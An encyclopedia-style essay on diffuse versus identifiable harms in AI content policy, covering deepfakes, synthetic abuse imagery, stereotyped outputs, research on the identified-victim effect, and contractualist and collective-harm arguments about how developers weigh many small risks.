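# Diffuse and Identifiable Harms in AI Content Policy

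## What diffuse harm is, and how it differs from harm to a particular person

Diffuse harm is harm spread across many people or many small causes, so that nobody can tie a single act to a single victim. AI content policy covers the laws, company rules and technical limits that govern what generative AI systems may produce. Within it, people who want to restrict material that depicts no real person and targets nobody usually argue that the material causes diffuse harm. The more familiar argument for restricting material is that it harms a particular person, such as someone whose face appears in a fake nude photograph. Legislators and courts argued over diffuse harm long before generative AI existed, chiefly in disputes over pornography and hate speech, and much of the current debate borrows from those disputes.

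Each fake nude image of a classmate harms a particular person who can be named. *Rise of deepfake cyberbullying poses a growing problem for schools* (Heather Hollingsworth, Associated Press, 2026) describes how AI-generated nude images spread through a Louisiana middle school in the fall of 2025. The authorities eventually charged two boys, but by then the school had expelled one of the victims for starting a fight with a boy she accused of making the pictures. Sergio Alexander, a Texas Christian University researcher quoted in the story, says many victims become depressed and anxious, partly because the images look real and keep resurfacing. In a survey covered by Schools Week's *Quarter of teachers report pupils use AI to generate sexual images*, almost one in four secondary teachers said a pupil at their school had made an AI sexual image of a classmate. UNICEF's *Deepfake abuse is abuse*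 (2026) estimates that at least 1.2 million children across 11 countries had their images turned into explicit deepfakes in one year, based on modelling from household surveys of roughly 1,000 internet-using 12- to 17-year-olds in each country.

Nobody posed for a sexual image of an invented minor, and it shows nobody's likeness. UNICEF counts both this image and one made from a real child's likeness as child sexual abuse material (CSAM, the term now preferred to "child pornography"), but for different reasons. When someone uses a real child's image, "that child is directly victimised". Where there is no identifiable victim, UNICEF's reasons are that the material normalises sexual exploitation, fuels demand for abusive content and makes it harder for police to find and protect children who need help. A speaker quoted by PoliticsHome on the UK's Crime and Policing Bill rejected the idea that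 such abuse is victimless. Her list of victims included people whose image offenders use, people forced to watch or copy the material, and any child whose real abuse goes undetected in "a sea of AI-generated material". An image of an invented minor has no victim of the first kind. The undetected child is real, but no one could say which of many thousands of images kept the police from finding her. Partly for that reason, United States courts have treated the two kinds of image very differently.

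### Three distinctions

People who call a harm "diffuse" may have any of three contrasts in mind, and they can easily switch between them without noticing.

One difference is whether anyone knows who the victim is. An identified victim is a particular person known to be suffering harm or to be at high risk of it. A statistical victim is someone who will probably suffer harm, though nobody can say who it will be. The economist Thomas Schelling introduced the idea in 1968, observing that the public will send in money for a six-year-old girl who needs an operation, yet barely react to news that without a new tax hospitals will decline and a few more patients will die. *The normative significance of identifiability* (Żuradzki 2018) distinguishes three cases. In the first, the victim's identity is discovered afterwards. In the second, there is a particular victim but nobody has the means to discover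 who. In the third, there is probably no fact about who the victim is. For example, after a mass vaccination, no particular child is the one who would have died without it. Żuradzki reserves the word "statistical" for the third case, although psychologists use it for all three. The narrow sense matters for content policy because the benefits of a ban may be of this kind. If banning a type of image prevents some abuse, there may be no particular child whom the ban spared.

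Harms and risks of harm also differ in whether they fall heavily on one person or thinly on a great many. Stefánsson, in *Identified Person "Bias" as Decreasing Marginal Value of Chances*, imagines a trapped miner who will certainly die without an expensive rescue. Spending the same money on safety would cut the risk of death for each of 100 other miners by almost one percentage point, so either choice saves about one life in expectation. The trapped miner is identified and also bears a concentrated risk. These features usually occur together, which is probably why writers so often treat them as the same.

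Żuradzki's vaccination cases show that whether victims can be identified is a separate question from whether the harm is concentrated. A virus threatens to kill a million children. One vaccine saves them all but leaves each with a paralysed leg, so the victims can be listed in advance even though the harm is spread across the whole million. Another saves everyone except about 1,000 carriers of a rare gene, who will die. The risk to those children is as concentrated as the risk to the trapped miner, but technical obstacles prevent doctors from identifying them beforehand.

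Harm can be spread across its causes as well as its victims. The philosopher Joel Feinberg called this accumulative harm. Kernohan (1995), in *Rights against Polluters*, gives the example of traffic, where no single car emits enough exhaust to hurt anybody but many cars together can make the air unhealthy. The person whose lungs suffer may well be identifiable, but nobody can identify a particular car as responsible.

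The remaining contrast is between mediated and direct harm. A harm is mediated if it reaches its victim only through the later choice of someone who saw the content, and direct otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Freedom of Speech* includes revealing a person's whereabouts to help a murderer among the kinds of speech that a state may uncontroversially restrict. That harm falls on one identified person, but it is mediated because it happens only if the murderer acts on the information. Exhaust is the opposite case, since its damage is spread thinly over a city but reaches people without anyone else's later decision. Of these contrasts, mediation is the one that creates difficulty for the tradition descending from Mill's harm principle, which permits coercion only to prevent harm to others.

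### Six kinds of output

The table places six outputs on the three distinctions. Several of the placements are open to argument.

| Output | Who is the victim? | How does the harm fall? | By what route? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake of a real person | An identified person | Heavily, on one person | Direct |
| Morphed image | A real person, whom viewers may be unable to name | Heavily, on one person | Direct |
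| Wholly synthetic sexual depiction of a minor | Statistical | Heavily on any child abused as a result; spread across many images as causes | Mostly mediated |
| Violent fiction | Statistical, if there is one | Heavily on anyone attacked as a result; spread across many works as causes | Mediated |
| Stereotyped portrait of a profession | A known group, no known individual | Thinly, across the group | Partly direct, partly mediated |
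| Uniform prose from one model | Nobody in particular | Thinly, across readers and writers | Through many small choices, none of them wrong |

A deepfake, a realistic synthetic portrayal of a real person, is a clear case of harm to a particular person, but it can also do diffuse harm. *Moderating Synthetic Content* (Fisher, Howard and Kira, 2024) cites a fake recording, released just before an election, of a politician discussing electoral fraud. The politician is an identified victim, but the voters who believed the recording were also harmed, each to a small degree, through their own votes. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) reports a similar overlap in its study of 1,331 child-related incidents, where the category for harm to a child's dignity and social identity occurred most often alongside population-level harm from toxic or distorted portrayals.

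A morphed image is a picture of a real person altered to show something that did not happen. Morphed images overlap with deepfakes, but they more clearly illustrate Żuradzki's distinction between unidentifiable and statistical victims. The person in the original photograph may never learn what someone did with it, and investigators may fail to trace her. She is then unidentifiable but not statistical, because there is a fact about who she is.

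The category of wholly synthetic depictions is less clear-cut than its name suggests. The UK government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) states that offenders train ordinary AI models on large quantities of abuse imagery or on the likeness of a specific child. It adds that the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes such material, discovered a web page linking to models that featured 128 named victims. An image that resembles no real person may therefore still derive from photographs of real abuse. The strain on police also fits the scheme badly, because it grows with the volume of material, much as exhaust pollution does, and does not depend on any viewer imitating what he saw.

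On the three distinctions, violent fiction is almost the same as the wholly synthetic depiction, because any victim is statistical and any harm depends on a reader's later choice. Yet developers treat the two in opposite ways. Fisher and colleagues note that safeguards on generative models typically do not prohibit explicitly fictional content, which is the main use of many audio-visual tools. The distinctions cannot explain this difference, so anyone defending it has to point to better evidence of effects in one case, or to something about the depiction itself.

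When a model draws people in a profession, the problem lies in the whole set of pictures. *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (Smith, Deng and colleagues, 2025) defines representational harm as assumptions and beliefs about social groups that can reproduce unjust hierarchies. The codebook in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) counts over-representation and under-representation as routes to stereotyping, and no single picture can have either property. Many surgeons are men, so a picture of a male surgeon is unobjectionable unless the model draws a man nearly every time, which a user who asked for one picture could not notice.

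Uniform prose is an even more diffuse harm. The same codebook lists the erasure of ways of speaking as a form of cultural dispossession, but an email that sounds like a million other emails hurts neither its sender nor its recipient. Evidence on this kind of harm is thin, partly because of how researchers collect it. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) analysed 499 publicly reported incidents and warns that the databases it used define an incident as a single event, so harms that build up over months or years, such as a loss of human creativity, seldom appear in them. Their absence from the counts is therefore weak evidence that they are not happening.

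### Grounds and means of restriction

People who want to restrict outputs that have no direct victim give several main reasons. The first is normalization, the claim that exposure makes conduct seem more common or more acceptable. The second is that synthetic material may increase demand for real material, though it may instead substitute for it. The third is the burden on police, who must sort real images from synthetic ones, often at scale. According to YJLC's *AI Child Sexual Abuse Material*, police are also beginning to encounter a "deepfake defence", in which offenders claim that genuine evidence of abuse is artificial. The fourth is cultural effect, which Smith and colleagues describe as harm to cultural communication, cultural property and social values.

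The last ground is that the depiction is wrong in itself, whatever its effects. Evidence about effects could in principle undermine the other four grounds, but not this one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that, for speech in general, showing harm is not sufficient to justify a restriction, and perhaps not even necessary, because the question is whether the speaker breaches a moral duty owed to others. Defenders of this ground therefore have to explain to whom the maker of an image owes that duty when the image shows no real person.

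Restrictions act at different stages. Criminal law usually punishes people after the event, but it can also cover conduct well before it. Under the UK's 2026 Act, a person who adapts, possesses or supplies an AI model optimised to create CSAM faces up to five years in prison, even if nobody has used the model to make an image. The UK government says the offence targets offenders who adapt models for this purpose and will not criminalise AI developers. Duties on platforms apply at the point of distribution. UNICEF wants companies to prevent such material from circulating, not just remove it afterwards. Even in the United States, where the law protects platforms from liability for much of what users post, that protection does not extend to CSAM.

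A company's usage policy is a contract term that prohibits certain uses of its product. OpenAI's 2024 rules prohibited users from using its service to harm themselves or others. Training a model to refuse requests can stop harmful output before it is produced, and developers commonly add filters that check what the model does produce. Developers need to test these safeguards, but British law long made this difficult because anyone who succeeded in producing child abuse images committed a crime. The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* announced a change to allow testing. Refusals leave less of a public record than prosecutions do. A commentary in Tech Policy Press, *AI's Content Moderation Moment Is Here*, raises the possibility that companies should report how often they reject prompts and why.

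Generative models raise the question of diffuse harm more sharply than books or films did because they produce content on request. Fisher and colleagues observe that this blurs the line between creator and consumer, since a person can supply the idea and then be the audience for the result. That person may be the only audience. If so, arguments about what a publication does to the public apply much less, leaving a claim about the effect on the person who asked.

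One policy also covers a very large number of requests. Suppose, for illustration, that one in a million requests of some type leads to a serious injury, and that the risks are independent. A novelist who writes a single scene of that type can reasonably ignore the risk. A developer who permits ten million such requests should expect about ten victims, with roughly a one in 22,000 chance of none. All ten would be statistical victims when the developer makes the decision. Refusing the requests would turn away about 9,999,990 that would have injured nobody. Scholars of social media content moderation disagree about a similar problem. Some want to judge the system as a whole, by the proportion between its benefits and its costs. Others hold that speech matters too much for that and that each decision has to be right on its own terms, however many there are.

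## Whether it matters morally that a victim can be identified

Schelling thought feeling explained why people respond differently to the girl who needs an operation and to the hospital patients whom a tax would save. He wrote that the death of a particular person stirs "anxiety and sentiment, guilt and awe, responsibility and religion", most of which disappears when the death is statistical. Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, quote the remark and add the case of Jessica McClure, a child trapped in a Texas well. Strangers sent her family more than $700,000, which might have saved hundreds of children if spent on preventive care.

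Philosophers call this pattern the identified person bias. On the definition Stefánsson adopts, people with this bias are more inclined to help, and to avoid harming, those they know to be at high risk of great harm than those who will suffer similar harm but have not yet been identified. Stefánsson does not mean "bias" as a criticism. Psychologists can test whether people have this inclination, but experiments on donations cannot answer the moral question of whether they ought to have it.

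### Do people favour identified victims?

Small and Loewenstein tested whether people respond to identification itself or to what usually comes with it, such as a face or a sad story. In their laboratory study, 76 students each received $10 in tokens, and half then lost the money by drawing a card. Those who kept theirs could give some to a student who had lost. Each drew the loser's number from a bag, either just before or just after deciding how much to give, and nobody learned whose number it was. Students who drew before deciding gave $3.42 on average, compared with $2.12 for those who drew afterward. About as many in each group gave nothing, so drawing early affected only the amount people gave.

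The field study had a similar design. Researchers paid 234 people around Pittsburgh $5 for an unrelated survey and then showed them a letter from Habitat for Humanity, a housing charity, describing four families in need of a home. Half the letters said that the charity had already chosen a family, and half that it was going to choose one, but neither version identified the family. People gave $2.93 on average when the charity had already chosen and $2.33 when it had not, a difference that only just reached statistical significance.

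Later experiments identified victims more fully, with names, ages and photographs. Kogut and Ritov (2005), in *The "identified victim" effect*, compared appeals for one sick child with appeals for eight, and found that identification raised donations mainly when there was a single child. When other researchers repeated one of these experiments with 1,835 Americans, identification made no difference for either one child or eight. Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007), in *Sympathy and callousness*, reported that teaching people about the bias made them give less to identified victims and no more to statistical ones. FORRT's atlas of replications, in its entry *Sympathy and callousness*, lists one attempt to repeat that work. Maier and colleagues made the attempt in 2024 and found no identified victim effect.

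Lee and Feeley (2016), in *The identifiable victim effect*, pooled 41 studies and found a correlation of 0.05 between identification and helping, so identification accounts for about a quarter of one per cent of the variation. Even that may be too high, because the largest studies in the pool showed almost nothing. When Maier and colleagues reanalysed the same data and allowed for unpublished null results, their estimate fell to 0.002, and the data were about fifteen times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one. Lake (2026) reports in *New study screens charitable giving research for findings that actually replicate* that a 2026 review by René Bekkers and colleagues found that the effect failed to hold up in field experiments and in a registered report, a study that a journal accepts before anyone knows the results.

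The popular claim that one named child reliably raises more money than a statistic is therefore probably wrong, or the effect is very small. The two replications described above used names and pictures, so they do not directly test Small and Loewenstein's narrower finding about a victim already drawn from a bag. They also concern five-dollar gifts by individuals, and a null result there does not change the fact that many governments pay for dialysis and intensive care when prevention would avert more deaths for the same money.

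### Arguments for giving identified people priority

Several defences of giving priority to identifiable victims grew out of contractualism, T. M. Scanlon's theory that an action is right only if it is allowed by principles that nobody could reasonably reject. On this theory, people may object to a principle only because of what it does to them personally, and different people's objections cannot be added together. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, gives the example of Ann, whom we ought to save from a fatal illness rather than spare any number of other people a mild headache.

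Contractualists disagree about how to treat risk. Ex post contractualists judge an act by the harms people end up suffering, without discounting them for having been unlikely. Ex ante contractualists, such as Johann Frick, judge it by the prospects each person had before the act. On their view, a one-in-a-thousand risk of death gives a person a complaint only a thousandth as strong as certain death would.

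The two views disagree about Żuradzki's vaccination cases. Suppose the alternative to the paralysing vaccine gives each of the million children a 999-in-1,000 chance of a complete cure and a one-in-1,000 chance of death. If life with a paralysed leg is four-fifths as good as life in full health, the paralysing vaccine has an expected value of 8 out of 10 for each child and the risky one 9.99. Every parent would choose the risky vaccine. Frick thinks a government should too, since it can then tell each child that it did what was in that child's interest. Ex post contractualists foresee about a thousand deaths, each worse than a paralysed leg, and seem committed to choosing paralysis for everyone. If doctors already know which thousand children the risky vaccine will fail, Frick also chooses paralysis, because those children face certain death.

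Frick argues for rescuing the trapped miner, whom he calls Jones, by first comparing two people. If we can either save Ann from certain death or cut Bob's risk of death from 3% to 1%, Ann's claim is clearly stronger. If better safety equipment would reduce the risk for a hundred miners by the same amount, none of them has a stronger claim than Bob had, and contractualists do not add claims together. So Jones has the strongest claim and we should rescue him, although we should then expect two more of the others to die than if we had bought the equipment. Anyone who rejects this conclusion has to deny that claims weaken as the probability of harm falls, or accept that claims can be added together.

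Stefánsson reaches a similar result in the original case without contractualism, by proposing that chances of survival have decreasing marginal moral value. Just as an extra pair of shoes matters more to someone with none than to someone with ten, an extra tenth of a chance of living matters more, morally, when it goes to someone who would otherwise probably die. Suppose, for illustration, that the moral value of a person's chance is its square root. Taking the trapped miner from 0 to 1 adds 1. Taking another miner from 0.98 to 0.99 adds about 0.005, so it would take 199 such miners, or about two expected lives, to outweigh the rescue. A different curve would give a different number. But Stefánsson argues that, on any reasonable curve, we should abandon the rescue if the money could instead cut the risk for ten million miners by ten percentage points each, which would save a million lives.

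This argument doesn't depend on knowing who the miner is, and it can favour people nobody has identified. Żuradzki describes five men who will all die unless we act. We can save Anthony for certain, or save one of the other four without knowing which. He uses the case against Norman Daniels's related view that fairness requires spreading chances. On the square-root scale, saving Anthony adds 1, while giving each of the other four a one-in-four chance adds 2, so by this argument we should leave Anthony to die.

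Zameska (2025), in *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*, defends priority on ex post grounds. Suppose you must either fire a six-chamber revolver loaded with one bullet at the person in front of you, or destroy a closed box that has a one-in-six chance of containing a person. Either way there is a one-in-six chance of one death, so it may seem fair to toss a coin.

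Zameska disagrees, arguing that contractualism rests on the value of a relationship between actual people who can justify themselves to one another. "The person in the box" is a standpoint that represents someone we cannot pick out, and it gives us no reasons if nobody occupies it. If the box is full, two people have equally strong objections, so you can defend either destroying the box or firing the gun. If the box is empty, destroying it wrongs nobody, whereas firing the gun endangers a real person for no one's sake. You can therefore defend destroying the box whatever it contains, but firing the gun only if the box is full. Zameska concludes that we should give priority to standpoints that we know somebody occupies.

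On this account, identifying a victim matters only as evidence that a victim exists. Identified people therefore have no advantage where statistical deaths are practically certain, as in the vaccination case. The verdict on the choice also depends on whether the box was empty, which you could not have known. Someone who thinks we should judge choices by the evidence available at the time can reply that a one-in-six chance of killing a person was reason enough to toss the coin.

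### Numbers and information

Statistical victims turn out to be real people. In a dispute over whether to spend limited money on treating or preventing AIDS in Africa, the bioethicists Dan Brock and Daniel Wikler argued for prevention on the ground that "statistical lives saved are just as real as identified lives saved". Frick can accept this, because he claims only that each of those people faced a small risk when we made the choice. Rüger answers that adding up risks differs from adding up headaches. When many miners each run a small risk, one of them may well die, whereas nobody suffers a million headaches.

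Frick's view can also favour one known person over a great many unknown ones. With 1,000 other miners instead of 100, rescuing Jones means twenty more expected deaths among them. Frick concedes that this goes too far and allows concern for overall well-being to override the theory in such cases. Rüger objects that ex post contractualists could make the same exception whenever their own theory went wrong, and that a theory that needs so many outside considerations to correct it explains little. Zameska faces a similar difficulty if the closed box might hold a hundred people. Zameska replies that the problem comes from contractualists' refusal to add up complaints, not from risk, but grants that critics could turn this into an objection to contractualism itself.

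Ex ante contractualism also lets what you know determine whom you should save. Rüger imagines a villain who has locked 26 hostages in glass boxes, 25 of heavy glass and one of ordinary glass. You must choose whether he shoots at the ordinary box, killing the person inside, or at the other 25, leaving their occupants slightly disfigured, with a well-being of 9.5 out of ten. If you can see that Zeta is in the ordinary box, any contractualist will tell you to save her. If the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is where, each hostage has an expected well-being of 9.62 if the villain shoots at the ordinary box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others. Frick must then let the hostage in the ordinary box die to spare 25 people a much smaller injury, even though the hostages and the injuries are the same in both cases.

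Żuradzki raises the same difficulty about the vaccine that fails for carriers of a rare gene. Frick's view favours the paralysing vaccine if a test for the gene is cheap and the risky one if the test is too expensive, though the same children carry the gene in both cases. What people ought to do would then depend partly on how willing they were to find out who the carriers were. It is also unclear what counts as identifying someone. A public official learns almost nothing about a person from a surname or an identity number, and Żuradzki sees no moral reason to help someone because the official has that information.

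Żuradzki also rejects Caspar Hare's defence of giving priority to identified victims. Hare relies on cases in which there is no fact about who would have died, so a vaccine gives a very small benefit to each of a million children rather than a great benefit to any one of them. Żuradzki thinks it arbitrary to decide on this basis, because doctors would have to choose differently depending on whether the vaccine fails at random or because of a hidden gene, even though they could not identify the children in either case. He also points out that Hare limits the principle to choices between one identified person and one statistical person, which makes it almost irrelevant to policy.

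Yet Żuradzki worries about telling people to treat everyone equally, because Small and colleagues found that such teaching lowers total giving. That worry now has less support, because Maier and colleagues failed to find that people give more to identified victims in the first place.

Suikkanen (2019), in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, tries to combine the two views. Suppose Jones plays Russian roulette on Smith. If the gun does not fire, Smith can still complain that Jones put him at risk, and if it does, he can complain of both the risk and the death. Suikkanen therefore lets people object after the event to both the harm they suffered and the risk they faced, and adds the two complaints together within each person's life. A child whose genes made the harm certain from the start has a stronger complaint than one who suffered it by bad luck, because she faced a greater risk, and this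 holds whether or not anyone knew who she was.

The synthesis has a drawback in the vaccination case. To recommend the risky vaccine, Suikkanen has to say that a child who was certain to end up with a paralysed leg has a stronger complaint than a child who died after running a one-in-a-thousand risk. That would be hard to tell the dead child's parents. Suikkanen says that some version of the view, with suitable weights for risk, will match whatever the right answers are. This protects the view from counterexamples, but it also means that the view can't be applied until someone has chosen the weights.

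### A deepfake and a permissive policy

The developer in the earlier example permits ten million requests and expects about ten people to suffer serious injury as a result. If those ten could be anyone in a country of fifty million, each inhabitant runs a risk of one in five million. A woman whose face a user wants to put on a nude body is almost certain to suffer harm if the developer allows it. On Frick's view, her complaint is far stronger than anyone's complaint about permitting the ten million requests. That policy may well be acceptable, since even a modest loss to a refused user can outweigh so small a risk. Ex post contractualists give each of the ten injured people a full-strength complaint. If each injury is worse than anything a refused user loses, they seem bound to refuse all ten million requests. Critics have long objected that the same reasoning would forbid aviation and bridge-building.

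The woman's complaint is stronger on Frick's view, but not because she is named. Suppose the photograph shows a stranger whom neither the user nor the developer could trace. She is just as certain to be harmed, and it would be absurd if the developer's duty to her depended on a successful image search. Now suppose someone asks for a short biography of a named politician, which has perhaps a one-in-a-million chance of helping a stalker. The politician is identified but has almost no complaint. In both cases the strength of the complaint depends on the probability and severity of the harm. Frick's own view has trouble with the untraceable stranger, because for all the developer knows she could be any of millions of people. He would have to say that her face is enough to identify her, or else discount her complaint as he discounts the complaint of the hostage in the opaque box.

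Frick's account does place one useful limit on developers. He requires that a policy be justifiable to each person at every later stage as well as in advance. He adds this requirement to rule out schemes such as a lottery for compulsory medical experiments, which might be a good bet for everybody beforehand. A developer therefore could not defend making the nude image by saying that its general rules were in everyone's interest when it wrote them, because by the time the request arrives, the woman's prospects are much worse than everyone else's.

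Developers increasingly leave it to the model to estimate the probabilities of harm. *Narrative over Numbers* (Raiyan, 2026) reports that large language models also show the identifiable victim effect, and that alignment training and reasoning can amplify it. A model with that tendency might give a name in a request more weight than the risk warrants.

Zameska's argument bears most directly on images that depict no real person. When someone requests such an image, the user certainly exists but a victim may not. Zameska draws a conclusion only about equal burdens but suggests that where burdens differ, we might discount a possible victim's complaint by the probability that the victim exists. If the risks are independent, this discount nearly disappears over ten million requests, because somebody will almost certainly suffer. But the risks may not be independent. If there is an even chance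 that images of a certain kind never lead anyone to commit abuse, there is at least an even chance that permitting them creates no victims of that sort, however many are permitted.

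## When many small effects add up to a harm

In the example of the ten million requests, nearly every request is harmless and a few are disastrous. Other harms build up from many contributions, none of which is disastrous. Pollution is the standard example. *Do I Make a Difference* (Kagan 2011) starts with a factory owner who releases poison into a stream and kills a girl who drinks from it. Kagan then gives the factory a tall smokestack, so that the wind scatters the poison and nobody breathes in more than one molecule from it, which is too little to make anyone ill. But thousands of other factories do the same, so people breathe in thousands of molecules and some of them fall sick. If any one owner had released no poison, nobody would have been healthier.

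Feinberg's concept of accumulative harm is awkward for the harm principle he defended. In *Harm to Others*, Feinberg (1984) treats preventing harm as a legitimate purpose of coercive law, yet a law against smokestacks coerces owners even though none of them alone has made anyone ill. Few people conclude that owners should be free to pollute. Levin, in *The Cost of Free Speech*, recommends that the state regulate the emissions of new cars and fine only drivers whose exhaust exceeds the standard. Kernohan thinks such rules cannot rest on anyone's rights, because a right is a claim against somebody and no single driver has made the air unhealthy. He would base them on people's interests, since the combined exhaust damages those interests even if no driver has violated a right.

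In a later book, Kernohan (1998) compared an oppressive culture to dirty air. One contemptuous joke about women or a racial minority does very little, but members of those groups who hear thousands of them from childhood may come to believe that they are worth less than others, and plan their lives around that belief without noticing where it came from. Kernohan counts this as harm to their self-respect and to their ability to find out what is good for them. In a passage that Levin quotes, he writes that one man's solitary use of pornography "may be totally harmless", but that the whole system of production and consumption reinforces men's false beliefs about sex and affects women's beliefs about their own worth.

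Kernohan prefers what he calls an advocacy strategy to prosecuting the man who tells the joke. Under this strategy, the state pays for education and supports groups that oppose inequality, but leaves the public to judge the ideas. Levin puts the main responsibility on the state, for letting the contempt build up. Both arguments give a developer little reason to refuse one user's request for a joke, but some reason to look at what its model produces in total. If the model draws nearly every surgeon as a man, for example, the developer can change the proportions without refusing anyone a picture.

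The comparison with pollution has limits. Cooter and Porat (2005), in *Total Liability for Excessive Harm*, point out that an environmental agency can often measure the total harm from pollution far more easily than each polluter's share. Nobody has a reliable measure of the total harm from contempt. A molecule of poison also has the same effect regardless of who released it or why, whereas a novel that quotes racist insults may make its readers less racist. A limit on the quantity of insulting language, the closest equivalent to an emissions standard, would treat the novel the same as sincere insults.

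### The harmless torturers

Derek Parfit invented the best-known test of whether a negligible contribution can be wrong. Nefsky's *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm* discusses a version in which a thousand torturers share a machine that gives electric shocks to one victim. Each turns the dial up one notch, which raises the current too little for the victim to feel any change, but after a thousand turns the victim is in agony. Each torturer can argue that he did nothing wrong because the pain would have been just as bad without his turn. A user who posts one demeaning picture among millions could make the same argument.

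Kagan answers that people who say this are usually overlooking a small chance of making a large difference. Suppose a butcher orders another crate of 25 chickens each time he has sold 25. Most purchases change nothing, but every twenty-fifth one causes the farm to raise and kill 25 more birds. A shopper who doesn't know how many the butcher has sold has a one-in-25 chance of causing 25 deaths. Her expected effect is one death, the same as the average effect per shopper.

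The torturers are a harder case for Kagan, because no single notch on the dial seems to make the difference that the twenty-fifth chicken does. He concedes that if a turn of the dial had no chance of changing how the victim feels, its expected harm would be zero. He and others reply that this cannot be true of every turn, because then the thousandth setting would feel the same as the first. As Venkatesh (2023) explains in *Inefficacy, Pre-emption and Structural Injustice*, Nefsky is not persuaded, because this is the sorites paradox, in which removing one grain never seems to stop a heap from being a heap. She thinks the paradox is a puzzle for everyone, not a proof that some notch must matter.

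In *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism* (2018), Mark Budolfson objects that Kagan's reasoning can fail even where there are clear thresholds. He imagines Richard, who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts every month and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000. Richard will print 25,000 the next month only if he sells more than 18,000. A customer who knows this can be almost certain her purchase won't be the 18,001st, so her expected effect is close to zero shirts, whereas Kagan's argument would make it about one. Budolfson thinks supply chains for meat have similar slack. *Collective Harm and the Inefficacy Problem*, a survey by Nefsky, adds a related doubt. As *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020) describes it, one person has either a tiny chance of affecting the outcome or a chance of affecting it only slightly.

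*When is Inefficacy Objectionable* (2020) replies by asking how many people would have to change course before the outcome changed. If a modest number would be enough, each of them has a real chance of making the difference. If even a very large group would not be enough, the group has no more reason to act than the individual does, and what each should do doesn't conflict with what all should do.

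A developer is more like someone who orders 5,000 of Richard's shirts at once than like a single shopper. An order that size would push his sales past 18,000 in any ordinary month. A rule about a category of output determines millions of outputs at once, so slack is a much better excuse for a user than for the developer. It excuses the developer only if the culture is so full of similar material that even ten million more examples would change nothing.

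Other philosophers accept that a contribution may make no difference and look for the wrong in what people do together. Parfit proposed that an act that harms nobody may still be wrong if it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. Vance (2025) doubts that harms can be imperceptible in the way Parfit supposed, and reports that Parfit thought it might be better to appeal to groups because more people would accept that approach. Shrader-Frechette (1987) argues that probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates how likely an act is to cause harm, deals with these cases better than Parfit's account.

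Nefsky asks why someone whose act contributes nothing should count as part of the group that does the harm. Christopher Kutz answers that people share in what a group does when they intend to play a part in its project. If you and a friend have a picnic and your friend spreads the blanket over a flower bed while you fetch the drinks, you owe the gardener some response too. But Nefsky notes that you did nothing you ought not to have done, so being answerable for a harm is not the same as acting wrongly. Many harms also involve no joint project. Drivers don't intend to help each other warm the climate, and people who separately ask a chatbot for a demeaning joke don't intend to act together either.

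Nefsky thinks fairness doesn't supply the missing reason either. She imagines a group pushing a car uphill, one of whom has the muscles of a two-year-old. His pushing wouldn't move the car any faster or make the work easier for anyone, so it can't be his fair share. A torturer who is paid fifty dollars to turn the dial can make the same argument about himself. Nefsky doesn't think he is blameless, but she argues that nobody can blame him by appealing to the group until they have explained how his turn helped cause the pain.

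Theories about groups are less necessary for a developer, because all the outputs come from its own model. Its best excuse is that users would have got the material from somebody else. Venkatesh calls this pre-emption and illustrates it with a story by Bernard Williams. George, a chemist, is deciding whether to take a job developing chemical weapons, and knows that another scientist will do the same work if he refuses. The work has large effects, but they will be the same whether or not George takes the job. Pre-emption is usually partial. Venkatesh thinks that if you cut your own carbon emissions by a tonne, total emissions will probably fall by less than a tonne, since other people will burn some of the fuel you left.

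### Adding up burdens across people

Many small causes can add up to a serious harm to one person, as they do for the torturers' victim, who suffers all thousand notches. Whether we may add together small burdens that fall on different people is a separate question. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* (Steuwer, 2021) describes Scanlon's example against doing so. Jones is receiving painful electric shocks in a television transmitter room, and the only way to free him is to interrupt a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Scanlon thinks we should free Jones however many millions are watching, because no viewer loses anything comparable to what Jones suffers, and no one suffers the viewers' combined disappointment.

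Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, traces this verdict to contractualists' refusal to add up different people's objections and to their principle that you can't reasonably reject a rule because it burdens you if every alternative would burden someone else much more. Critics can reply that each doubling of the number of viewers seems to strengthen the case for letting the match continue, and that it would be odd if no number were ever enough. Ordinary practice also supports them, since we build roads for convenience although we know that some people will die on them.

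The philosopher Alex Voorhoeve defends a limited version of Scanlon's position. He allows us to add up smaller claims only if each is large enough to be relevant compared with the strongest claim on the other side. He counts a claim as relevant if a person could permissibly spare herself the smaller harm instead of saving a stranger from the greater one. No number of headaches outweighs a death, because you may not let a stranger die to avoid a headache. But enough people losing their legs might outweigh a death, since you might be permitted to let a stranger die to save your own legs.

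In disputes over content, this restriction on adding favors whichever side includes the person with the most at stake. Suppose a million people each find a satirical image mildly insulting, and the state proposes to imprison the man who made it. Under the restriction, their annoyance can't be added together to justify his sentence. Even if he would lose only a modest freedom, his loss may be greater than any one of theirs. Kernohan's argument is compatible with the restriction only if some individual has suffered a serious injury over a lifetime of contempt. In that case we are adding up harms to one person, as we do with the torturers' victim, rather than harms to different people.

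The position reverses if the content leads to a rare but terrible crime. Each refused user loses a picture or a scene in a story, while the victim may lose her life, and opponents of adding up small complaints won't let ten million lost pictures outweigh her life. But users can appeal to the same principle on the ex ante view, which judges complaints by the risk each person faces beforehand. Each potential victim then has only a small complaint, and these complaints may not be added together either.

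Steuwer offers a compromise. In one of his cases, a government must release a hazard either in Florida, where Bob Johnson will lose a leg, or over forty million Californians, one of whom has a gene that makes it fatal. Nobody knows who has the gene. Steuwer thinks the government should choose Florida, because that person's complaint against certain death shouldn't be discounted for the small chance that any given Californian is the victim. If a roulette wheel would pick the victim instead, he thinks nobody has such a complaint, because no particular Californian is certain to die. To apply this to images that might encourage abuse, a developer would need to know whether a particular child was already certain to be harmed when the user made the request. Nobody can know that, and the answer may depend on whether human choices involve real chance.

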